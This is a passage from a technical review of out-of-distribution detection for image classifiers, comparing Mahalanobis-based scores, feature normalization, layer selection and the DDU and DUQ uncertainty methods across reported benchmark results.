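Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs mainly in directions that classification doesn't need. They were puzzled that Lee and colleagues' detector worked at all, because they thought it implausible that the classes share a covariance. A softmax layer compares feature vectors largely by angle, so the classes spread outwards from the origin in different directions.

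One study split the 512 feature directions of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the most variance, which account for about 70% of the total variance, and the other 503.

| Directions used | Classification accuracy | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

The columns are not perfectly matched, because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted class means before finding the directions for detection but not for classification, but the contrast is still large. Nine directions are enough for classification, which makes sense because ten class means span at most nine dimensions. The other directions are nearly useless for classification but detect house numbers as well as the full distance does.

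Kamoi and Kobayashi's marginal Mahalanobis distance, which uses a single Gaussian fitted without class labels, also scored 0.939. This undermines the original reason for the method. Lee and colleagues derived their Gaussians from the softmax classifier, but the detector works on this test because of information the classifier hardly uses.

Ren and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. The CIFAR-10 images deviated more than the CIFAR-100 images only along the 120 directions with the most variance. Along the other 520, both groups deviated by about the same amount, so those directions added noise to the score. The marginal distance had an AUROC of only 0.529 on this pair.

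The two findings are compatible. House numbers look different from photographs of animals and vehicles in ways that have little to do with the classes, and they deviate in directions where familiar images barely vary. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have much the same style and differ mainly in which objects they show. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) similarly reports that Mahalanobis methods tend to do well when the context of an image changes and poorly when its meaning does.

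### How noise drowns the signal

Ren and colleagues illustrate the near-OOD failure with a simulation of 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only the first feature distinguishes the two classes from each other and from the OOD inputs. Its mean is −1 in one class and 1 in the other, and the OOD inputs are centred at −3 and 3. An OOD input typically lies eight standard deviations from the nearest class on this feature, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the other 1,023 features add a random amount to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45. These values imply an AUROC of about 0.83, and Ren and colleagues measured 0.831. Relative distance removed the noise from those features and separated OOD from in-distribution inputs perfectly.

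Results on real data were more modest. The softmax column uses the highest class probability.

| Familiar data | OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| DNA of ten bacterial classes | DNA of 60 other classes | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |

Relative distance was better than plain distance in every row, but its lead over softmax on the photographs was at most 0.009. On the first pair, Ren and colleagues also tried keeping only the directions with the most variance, and the AUROC peaked at 0.797 with 76 directions. Discarding the noisy directions therefore achieves most of relative distance's gain, but the engineer has to know how many to keep, which relative distance doesn't require.

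A more flexible density did not solve the problem. On the first pair, the choice of what to subtract mattered more than the shape of the density. Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns the shape of a distribution, and got an AUROC of 0.761. Subtracting a second flow fitted to all classes raised it to 0.783, still below the Gaussian version's 0.810.

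The DNA experiment also shows that a distance score can get worse as the classifier improves. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy and then levelled off.

The correction helps less when the features are well suited to the task. With a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, relative distance raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.672 to 0.799. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, plain distance reached 0.944 and relative distance 0.931. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning removes features that do not distinguish the classes, which would leave little noise to subtract.

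*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance instead. Plain distance again performed poorly on near-OOD images with a ResNet-18, and the adjustment improved detection with both plain and relative distance.

### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace another failure to the norm, or length, of the feature vector. If the features of a class are Gaussian, their lengths should be nearly equal. For example, a vector of 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 has a length of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Müller and Hein found that the feature lengths of SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy, varied far more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes.

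In this network, longer feature vectors got higher distances, whether or not the images were familiar. Müller and Hein tested this by rescaling the features of OOD images from NINCO, an image collection whose creators removed pictures of ImageNet objects. The detector caught every OOD image when they doubled the length of the features, and accepted every one when they halved it or shrank it to zero.

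A detector can accept a vector of zeros as normal. Training images have an average squared distance of 1,024 from their own class means, because there are 1,024 features. The zero vector therefore scores like a typical training image if its squared distance from any of the 1,000 class means is about 1,024. Plain black or single-colour images tend to produce short feature vectors, so the detector can miss images that should be among the easiest to reject.

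Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means and the shared covariance, and does the same to each new input:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}.$$

L2 normalization divides each feature vector by its length, so $(3, 4)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$ both become $(0.6, 0.8)$ and only direction affects the score. This assumes that length carries little information about how familiar an input is.

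Normalization also makes a shared covariance more realistic. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance deviates from the shared variance, averaged over directions. In SwinV2-B, normalization reduced the root-mean-square deviation from about 51% to 35%. It also spread false alarms over more classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar test images, the rejected ones came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalization and 728 after.

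### Results on 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein compared the scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet models. The table gives the average miss rate, the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. ViM, the strongest earlier method that doesn't use Mahalanobis distance, combines the output layer's scores with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

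| Score | Five OOD sets | The two near-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 34.9% | 52.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 38.9% | 53.3% |

These results are the strongest evidence that the fit matters, because the networks stayed the same. On NINCO, the miss rate for SwinV2-B dropped from 58.2% to 31.3%. Normalization improved plain distance in 41 of 44 models. It also removed the advantage of relative distance on near-OOD images, which suggests some of that advantage came from correcting for length.

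One extreme case, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, accounts for more than one of the 7.6 points of average improvement. Its miss rate fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. The gain was clearer on simple noise images. SwinV2-B missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 such tests before normalization and in none afterwards.

Müller and Hein found similar but smaller gains on CIFAR-100, where the average miss rate over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

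Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Their feature lengths already varied little, and normalization raised the miss rate of the base-size model from 25.7% to 28.3%. The other exception is an ordinary ResNet-50. Normalization reduced its misses on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but increased them on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%, so the length of its features evidently contained information about far-OOD images.

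The fit does not explain all of the difference between the augreg models. The augreg2 version starts from the same pretrained weights as the base-size model but is fine-tuned with a different learning rate and augmentation. It is slightly more accurate, but plain distance misses 54.2% of OOD images, about twice as many as with the original version. Normalization improves the fit and reduces this to 38.2%, which recovers only about half of the difference. The rest must come from what the network learned during fine-tuning.

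### Choosing how much to normalize

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) replaces the choice between raw and normalized features with an adjustable setting, $\beta$. Features keep their original length at $\beta = 0$ and are all scaled to length 1 at $\beta = 1$. The best value varies between models, so the paper proposes choosing it from two properties of the familiar data. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary around a typical point. The other is how quickly the variance within a class falls from its largest direction to its smallest. Together, these properties strongly predicted how well Mahalanobis scores worked. Choosing $\beta$ this way requires no OOD examples and often gave better results than either fixed setting.

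*MahaVar* (2026) keeps the full normalization and uses more than the distance to the nearest class. The usual score uses only that distance, so it gives the same value to an image whose distances to three classes are 10, 100 and 100 and to one whose distances are 10, 12 and 14. *MahaVar* reports that distances to the classes have a sharp minimum, as in the first image, and that using this pattern improves detection compared with using the minimum distance alone.

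### Which layer to measure

Most recent detectors take features from the last hidden layer. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (Anthony and Kamnitsas, 2023) shows that this layer can be a poor choice and that the best layer depends on what is unusual about the image.

One study trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart from those showing a collapsed lung, then added artificial marks to test images and measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. Earlier layers detected grey squares better than the last hidden layer did, while white rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Weighting the layers to best detect one kind of mark made detection of the other worse.

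Anthony and Kamnitsas then labelled half of the frontal X-rays in the CheXpert collection by hand and used them for two realistic tests of networks trained to recognize fluid around the lungs. In the first test, the training images included no patients with pacemakers, and the OOD images showed patients who had them. In the second, the network was trained only on images of men, and the OOD images were of women. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-18.

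| Score | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| Distance at the last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Distances at all layers, equal weights | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| The same without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Distance at the best single layer | 0.751 | 0.722 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax at the last hidden layer but scored much better elsewhere in the same network, so testing only that layer would wrongly suggest that the method doesn't work on X-rays. Anthony and Kamnitsas used the OOD images to choose the best layer, so the last row is an upper bound. The best layer was the 51st operation for pacemakers and the 44th for women.

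Adding up distances from different layers also gives more weight to layers with more channels. The average squared distance of the training images equals the number of features, so a layer with 512 channels contributes eight times as much to the sum as a layer with 64. A chest X-ray study mentioned in the survey of medical imaging corrects this by dividing each distance by the number of channels. But channel counts can't fully explain why dropping the last hidden layer helped so much, because other late layers of a ResNet-18 have just as many channels.

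Weights tuned on one set of OOD examples can also fail on another. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the full detector of Lee and colleagues for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on LSUN scenes was 0.982 when they tuned it on LSUN, but 0.434, worse than guessing, when they tuned it on house numbers. Tuning on Tiny-ImageNet transferred much better, with 0.984 on LSUN and 0.909 on house numbers. A user who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive can't tell in advance how well the tuned weights will transfer.

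Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors instead. They divide the network into four parts at the points where it reduces the image's resolution. Within each part, they standardize each layer's distances by their mean and standard deviation on the training images, then add them up. The system flags an image if any of the four scores exceeds its threshold. On images with pacemakers and images of women together, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of familiar and OOD images it classified correctly) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for one optimized weighting of the layers. They tuned the four thresholds on the same kinds of OOD images, so the result is a best case. Using four detectors also creates more opportunities for false alarms than using one.

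### Rankings in broad comparisons

The ranking of detectors changes with the network and the kind of OOD data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many scores on convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on four collections of small images. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. They then identified groups of top scores whose performance did not differ significantly. Under their measures, a score does better if it gives low confidence to wrong predictions as well as to OOD inputs, so their rankings are not directly comparable with rankings by AUROC.

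| Task | Convolutional networks | Fine-tuned vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing wrong predictions | Simple scores based on class probabilities | The same |
| Near-OOD inputs | Scores based on the margin between classes | Mainly scores based on reconstruction or residuals |
| More distant OOD inputs | Scores based on the geometry of the features become more competitive | Mainly scores based on reconstruction or residuals |

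Residual scores, such as ViM, measure what remains of a feature vector after removing its main directions. Their success on transformers fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that low-variance directions can help detect unfamiliar inputs. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that removing low-variance directions before scoring broadly improved detection on convolutional networks, so the same directions can help one kind of score and harm another.

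Results are just as mixed in the other benchmarks they summarize. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained, and no detector was best for every training recipe. In one medical imaging benchmark, no score beat the maximum softmax probability across all sources of failure, while in another, OpenMIBOOD, feature-based scores ranked highest.

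Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that these changes in rank can be predicted from neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to gather each class tightly around its mean and space the means evenly apart. Scores based on prototypes or class boundaries did better in more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or the shape of the data did better in less collapsed ones. They trained a simple model on VGG-13 networks to recommend a shortlist of scores from eight measurements of collapse, then tested it on ResNet-18 networks without showing it any OOD data from them. The average performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best available score was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single fixed score. The user still has to pick from the shortlist, and the test covered only a transfer between two convolutional architectures trained on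 small images.

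## Whether density scores need regularized features

Mukhoti and colleagues argue that a Gaussian density measures epistemic uncertainty only if the feature extractor is both sensitive and smooth, as the bi-Lipschitz condition requires. DDU gets sensitivity from residual connections (shortcuts around each block) and smoothness from spectral normalization. Later studies found that these constraints add little on harder tasks and can make the classifier less accurate on altered images.

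The answer matters most for spectral normalization. Many modern image classifiers already have residual connections, but adding spectral normalization means training the network again.

### DDU's ablation

Mukhoti and colleagues ran an ablation to find out what residual connections and spectral normalization (SN) each contribute. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10, which has residual connections, and a VGG-16, an older design without them, each with and without SN. They then fitted Gaussians to the features and averaged the AUROC over 25 runs.

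| Network | Trained on | OOD images | Entropy, no SN | Density, no SN | Entropy, SN | Density, SN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.941 | 0.979 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.913 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.891 | 0.911 |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 | 0.854 | 0.875 |
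| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.781 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.858 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.864 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.833 | 0.866 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.767 | 0.757 | 0.772 | 0.760 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.766 | 0.741 |

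On the Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization raised the density's AUROC by 0.018 against house numbers and by 0.004 to 0.005 on the other two sets. The first gain nearly halved the share of in-distribution and out-of-distribution pairs ranked in the wrong order, from 3.9% to 2.1%. Even without normalization, the density beat softmax entropy on all three sets. Mukhoti and colleagues call the effect of normalization minimal and conclude that sensitivity matters more than smoothness.

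Spectral normalization made the biggest difference to the density when the Wide-ResNet was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against Tiny-ImageNet. The density did worse than softmax entropy without normalization (0.781 against 0.815) but slightly better with it (0.831 against 0.826). This is the ablation's best evidence that a density score can need spectral normalization even when the network has residual connections.

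Feature collapse is only one possible explanation for that result. With so few images per class, DDU's CIFAR-100 covariances need a correction before they can be inverted, and normalization may have produced features that suit the correction better. With CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, the gain against the same OOD images was only 0.005. Fitting a single covariance, shared by all classes, to each CIFAR-100 network's features would help separate the two explanations.

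In distinguishing CIFAR-100 from house numbers, feature density scored 0.875 with or without spectral normalization. Normalization raised the score of softmax entropy, which doesn't use density, from 0.774 to 0.854.

On VGG-16, normalization changed the density's AUROC by at most 0.004, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The theory predicts this, because a layer without a shortcut can shrink the difference between two inputs to zero even with normalization.

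### Why two architectures don't isolate the shortcuts

Mukhoti and colleagues treat the gap between VGG-16 and the Wide-ResNet as evidence that densities need sensitive features. But the networks also differ in depth, width and accuracy. Without normalization, the Wide-ResNet classified 96.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and VGG-16 93.6%.

Softmax entropy was also worse at detecting OOD images on VGG-16, scoring 0.858 against house numbers compared with 0.944 on the Wide-ResNet. It is therefore fairer to compare how much density improves on entropy within each network. On CIFAR-10 without normalization, the improvement was larger for VGG-16, which has no shortcuts (0.035 to 0.041), than for the Wide-ResNet (0.015 to 0.022). On CIFAR-100, however, density scored below entropy for VGG-16 on both OOD sets.

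Architecture matters even when every network has shortcuts and spectral normalization. DDU, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against house numbers, scored 0.948 with a ResNet-50, 0.955 with a ResNet-110, 0.962 with a DenseNet-121 and 0.979 with the Wide-ResNet. That range is wider than the gain from normalization, and the Wide-ResNet without normalization scored 0.961, higher than the normalized ResNet-50.

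The DDU claim gets better support from an experiment with handwritten digits. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits and used FashionMNIST clothing as the OOD data:

| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early network | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

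Softmax entropy did about equally well on all three networks, so the density's improvement can't come from a network being better at OOD detection in general. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-O in the preprint, where the density scored only 0.517 on VGG-16 but about 0.6 on the two residual networks, while entropy scored close to 0.505 on all three.

Neither experiment distinguishes the effect of shortcuts from that of normalization. The digit experiment did not include a ResNet-18 without normalization, and the later study of probabilistic skip connections got equally good separation without normalization by using an intermediate layer. An ordinary ResNet-18 therefore seems to keep the information needed for this separation in its middle layers, even if some of it is lost by the last layer.

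A poor density score also doesn't prove that features have collapsed. Collapse always makes the densities of OOD and familiar images overlap, but Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that densities can overlap for other reasons. A badly fitting Gaussian is one of them.

Another test used small four-layer networks on the two-moons data. The feature density of a network with residual connections and spectral normalization was high only near the crescents, while that of a plain network with neither did not follow the data properly. These networks expand two input variables into 128 features, so they have room to preserve every difference between inputs, whereas image classifiers lack that room because they have fewer features than pixel values.

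### Removing the shortcuts from one architecture

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023) ran a cleaner comparison in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*. They trained the same architecture without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. They used a ResNet-18 for digits and CIFAR photographs, and a Wide-ResNet-28-10 for Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of tissue.

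Neither of the two methods they tested is DDU or DUQ:

- The Natural Posterior Network (NatPN) estimates the density of the features with a normalizing flow and uses it to decide how far to trust the network's prediction over a uniform default.
- DUE, the successor to DUQ that uses a Gaussian process, takes the entropy of its class probabilities as the uncertainty score.

NatPN is more similar to DDU because it also uses feature density. Unlike DDU, it trains the density and the network together, so the density can affect the features the network learns.

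Charpentier and colleagues first used a toy problem designed to cause collapse. The two classes were clusters of points that differed only in their horizontal position, so a classifier could ignore the vertical coordinate. A network without residual connections did ignore it, and adding them largely prevented this. Adding spectral normalization with a loose limit gave about the same result as residual connections alone. This is direct evidence that residual connections reduce collapse, though only in two dimensions.

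On images, the full bi-Lipschitz constraint improved OOD detection for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but brought no significant improvement on the harder CIFAR-100 and Camelyon tasks. The limits that worked best on validation data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN. Both are well above 1, so the normalization may have constrained these networks only weakly.

DDU's ablation showed nearly the opposite pattern, with its largest gain on CIFAR-100. The choice of OOD images may explain part of the difference. DDU's gain came with Tiny-ImageNet as the OOD set, which Charpentier and colleagues did not use. They did use images of house numbers, and normalization hadn't helped DDU's CIFAR-100 density on those either.

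The constraint also lowered accuracy on shifted data, meaning altered images that the classifier should still get right. For MNIST, Charpentier and colleagues made coloured digits by copying each grey image into three colour channels and setting one channel to zero. A network that discards colour can still classify these digits, but one whose features preserve colour passes unfamiliar values to its output layer, which can then make mistakes. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task introduce misleading correlations in this way.

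The coloured digits were also among the OOD images that the MNIST networks had to detect. Sensitivity to colour could therefore improve a network's result in one test and worsen it in the other. The value of that sensitivity depends on whether the user wants the network to reject a coloured 3 or classify it as a 3.

Training the network to reconstruct its input was not a good substitute. In the toy problem, the vertical coordinate collapsed despite the reconstruction loss. The loss improved results slightly on MNIST but not on CIFAR-100, and the reconstructed photographs had lost much of their detail.

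### Varying the strength of the constraint

If a constraint improves the uncertainty score, strengthening it should help, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this by training networks on MNIST at several constraint strengths and rotating the test digits by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. They measured how well each score separated correct predictions from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. They then correlated these results with constraint strength using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which measures how well the two orderings agree.

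| Method | Constraint | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | gradient penalty | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| DDU | spectral normalization | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| SNGP | spectral normalization | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| MIR | reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.96 |

MIR fits Gaussians to the features, as DDU does, but trains an extra branch to reconstruct the image. It was the only one of the four methods with a clear positive relationship. DUQ's scores got worse as its penalty grew. Postels and colleagues also tested OOD detection, with clothing and handwritten characters as the OOD images, and again found that the distance-based constraints had little influence. They suspect that ordinary distances between images mean too little for a network to benefit from preserving them.

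The signs for DDU and SNGP are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether the correlations use the spectral normalization limit or the strength of the constraint. A smaller limit is a stronger constraint, so DDU's −0.30 means that stronger normalization helped slightly if the correlations use the limit, and hurt slightly if they use the strength. The relationship for DDU is weak in both cases.

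The test is also a poor match for DDU's design. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 100 units, and Postels and colleagues state that spectral normalization requires residual layers. In DDU's earlier ablation on VGG-16, a network without shortcuts, normalization had almost no effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether normalization helps a residual network.

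The result for DUQ doesn't have this problem, because a gradient penalty works with any architecture. Postels and colleagues found that the best penalty weight was 0, both here and on CIFAR-10. But they chose the weight by validation loss, which favours a low value because the penalty competes with classification. In the original DUQ experiment, removing the penalty had made the model worse at detecting house numbers.

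### Regularized features with poor densities

Postels and colleagues also tested Gaussian densities on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Besides DDU and MIR, they included DCU, which uses contrastive training. Contrastive training teaches a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for other images.

| Method | How it regularizes the features | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
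|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | spectral normalization | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| MIR | reconstruction | 0.916 | 0.840 |
| DCU | contrastive training | 0.992 | 0.921 |

In the original experiments, DDU scored 0.979 and 0.913 on the same pairs of data sets. Residual connections and spectral normalization are therefore not enough to guarantee a good density score. The reimplementation used a loose normalization limit of 7 and only 100 features, and it fitted the Gaussians over 100 passes through the data instead of computing them in a single pass. Any of these changes could have contributed to the lower scores. The DDU score against house numbers also varied a lot between runs.

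MIR and DCU did much better without spectral normalization. Both still regularize their features, so their results are evidence against needing the bi-Lipschitz condition, but not against needing regularization. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive training might also produce suitable features, though it requires a lot of computation.

### Gaussian scores on ordinary networks

The strongest objection to the DDU claim is that Gaussian scores often work on networks with no added constraint. The plain Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues and the Mahalanobis++ score of Müller and Hein both worked on such networks.

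These results show that spectral normalization isn't necessary for a useful score. They are much weaker evidence about whether residual connections are necessary, because most of the successful "unconstrained" networks were ResNets or vision transformers, which have them.

The exception is VGG-16, which has no shortcut connections. Even without spectral normalization, its feature density beat its softmax entropy on all three CIFAR-10 tests. But the density did worse than entropy on CIFAR-100 and never matched an ensemble of VGG-16 networks. A density score can work without shortcut connections or spectral normalization, but the cases where it does are easier and the results are weaker.

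### How much the features themselves matter

Charpentier and colleagues also varied the pretraining data, training a ResNet-50 on either CIFAR-100 or the much larger ImageNet before adding the uncertainty method and continuing training on CIFAR-100. ImageNet pretraining raised the average AUROC over five OOD sets from 0.769 to 0.891 for NatPN's density-based score and from 0.817 to 0.902 for DUE's score. Accuracy also rose, from about 76% to 84% for NatPN and 82% for DUE.

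One of the OOD sets, STL-10, takes its images from ImageNet, so the pretrained network had already learned from similar pictures. That overlap can't explain the whole gain, because NatPN's score against house numbers also rose, from 0.657 to 0.920. More pretraining wasn't always better. NatPN scored 0.858 with no pretraining, well above its score with CIFAR-100 pretraining, possibly because in that case the researchers trained the network and the density together for 200 passes instead of 20.

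Newer architectures also helped. NatPN's density-based score rose from 0.818 with a ResNet-18 to 0.902 with a small Swin transformer. However, the transformer was the only network tested that didn't perfectly detect images of house numbers with every pixel value multiplied by 255, which should be among the easiest inputs to reject.

The choice of density model mattered at least as much as feature regularization. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, replacing a simple normalizing flow with a more flexible one raised NatPN's score from 0.510 to 0.729, while accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. Because the features and the flow were trained jointly, the features may have changed too, so a better density fit may not explain the whole gain.

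These gains are several times larger than most of those from spectral normalization in DDU's ablation, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Better features and a better fit therefore seem more promising places to start. Residual connections have moderate support, since they prevented collapse in a toy problem and nearly all the successful networks have them. However, none of these studies removed them from an image classifier and then fitted DDU's Gaussians. Spectral normalization is optional, but it sometimes improves a residual network's density scores. The CIFAR-100 result against Tiny-ImageNet is a reason to try it when an ordinary network's density does worse than its softmax entropy.

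## Whether one network can separate missing knowledge from ambiguous data

Missing knowledge and ambiguous data call for different responses. If a digit classifier is uncertain about shoes, an engineer can label some shoes and retrain it. More labels of the same kind won't help with a scrawl between a 3 and an 8, and a human reader may do no better. A single score such as DUQ's can't distinguish the two cases. DDU provides two scores to do so, but they work best when ambiguous images are common in the training data, as they were in DDU's main demonstration.

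### DUQ's single number

DUQ uses the highest kernel value as its certainty. The loss determines what that value should be for an ambiguous image. Suppose people label a certain kind of scrawl "3" with probability $p$. The average loss for that class is

$$-p\log K_3 - (1-p)\log(1-K_3),$$

which is lowest at $K_3 = p$. If people call the scrawl a 3 half the time and an 8 the other half, the ideal kernel values are 0.5 for both digits and 0 for the other eight. DUQ's certainty is then 0.5.

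With a length scale of 0.1, a kernel value of 0.5 corresponds to a mean squared distance of $2\sigma^2 \ln 2 \approx 0.014$. An image of a shoe gets this value if its features lie at that distance from the centroid for "7" and far from every other centroid. An ambiguous digit at the same distance from its nearest centroid gets the same value, so the user cannot tell from the value alone whether the input is ambiguous or unlike the training data.

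The ten kernel values together contain more information than the highest one alone. They add up to 1 for the scrawl and 0.5 for the shoe. But the sum is not a reliable test either, because a shoe could land near two centroids at once and training only approximates the ideal values.

Giving a scrawl a value of 0.5 for both "3" and "8" can also increase the loss on clean digits. Van Amersfoort and colleagues explain that DUQ expresses ambiguity by placing two centroids close together and mapping ambiguous inputs near both. If the two classes shared a weight matrix, their centroids could be at most 0.055 apart in mean squared distance. A perfect 3 would then have a kernel value of at least 0.06 for "8", and every clean 3 and 8 would add to the loss. DUQ's separate matrices loosen this constraint, but if scrawls are rare, bringing the centroids together does little to reduce the training loss.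 According to Mukhoti and colleagues, if the centroids stay far apart, the scrawl lies between them and the exponential decay makes it look far from both, just like an OOD input.

DUQ does respond to ambiguous data. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on two overlapping clusters of points, its certainty was lower where the clusters overlapped.

### DDU's two scores

DDU uses feature density to decide whether an input is familiar, and softmax entropy to decide whether a familiar input is ambiguous:

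| Feature density | Softmax entropy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Familiar and clear, so the user can rely on the prediction |
| High | High | Familiar but ambiguous |
| Low | Ignored | OOD, so the user should not rely on the prediction |

The entropy threshold, like the density threshold, comes from the training data. The rule ignores entropy when the density is low, so it does not give two measurements for every input. A smudged letter shown to a digit classifier is both unfamiliar and hard to read, but DDU would flag it only as out-of-distribution.

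Mistakes in the density also affect how the user interprets the entropy. If an OOD image has high density and high entropy, the rule classifies it as familiar but ambiguous. This could happen often on ImageNet-O, where DDU's density was only moderately better than chance at detecting OOD images.

### Why one mixture cannot do both jobs

The Gaussians that DDU fits also give class probabilities through Bayes' rule, so an engineer might hope to drop the softmax layer and get both scores from the mixture. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this fails in general because of what they call an objective mismatch. For a feature vector $z$ with label $y$, the mixture's log-probability splits into two terms:

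$$\log q(y, z) = \log q(y \mid z) + \log q(z).$$

Gaussian discriminant analysis maximizes the sum of the average $\log q(y \mid z)$, which must be high for good class probabilities, and the average $\log q(z)$, which must be high for a good density. If a small change to the Gaussians can still improve one term at that maximum, it worsens the other by the same amount.

One set of Gaussians can achieve both aims if the classes form completely separate clusters. Ambiguous data prevent this separation because similar features come with different labels. The mismatch therefore matters most when a user needs to measure ambiguity.

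Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate this with three clusters of points in a plane, where 4% of the labels are wrong. They fitted three Gaussians in different ways and measured the average loss for each aim, where lower is better.

| What the fit optimizes | Loss on the labels | Loss on the density |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.179 | 5.300 |
| Both together (GDA) | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Density | not applicable | 4.707 |

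GDA's density estimate was almost the best, but its loss on the labels was 21% higher than the lowest. Gaussians must overlap widely to represent ambiguity, and then they describe only loosely where the data lie. GDA's Gaussians were tighter, and they gave one ambiguous point between the clusters an entropy close to zero.

The same weakness appeared on CIFAR-10 with a spectrally normalized Wide-ResNet. The mixture's test accuracy was 95.88%, close to the softmax layer's 95.97%, but its expected calibration error was 4.12%, compared with 2.23% for softmax. In a space with 640 features, small differences in distance can make a mixture very confident. A typical squared distance is about 640, but if two classes have the same frequency and covariance, a gap of only 10 in squared distance gives odds of 148 to 1 in favor of the nearer class.

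These calibration errors were measured before temperature scaling, which reduced the softmax layer's error to 0.85%. An engineer could also rescale the mixture's class probabilities without changing its density, so some of the gap might be easy to remove.

### Why softmax entropy is inconsistent on unfamiliar inputs

DDU does not use softmax entropy for unfamiliar inputs because networks trained on the same data can give the same input very different entropies. Mukhoti and colleagues derive this from how deep ensembles behave, by splitting predictive entropy into mutual information and the average entropy of the individual networks.

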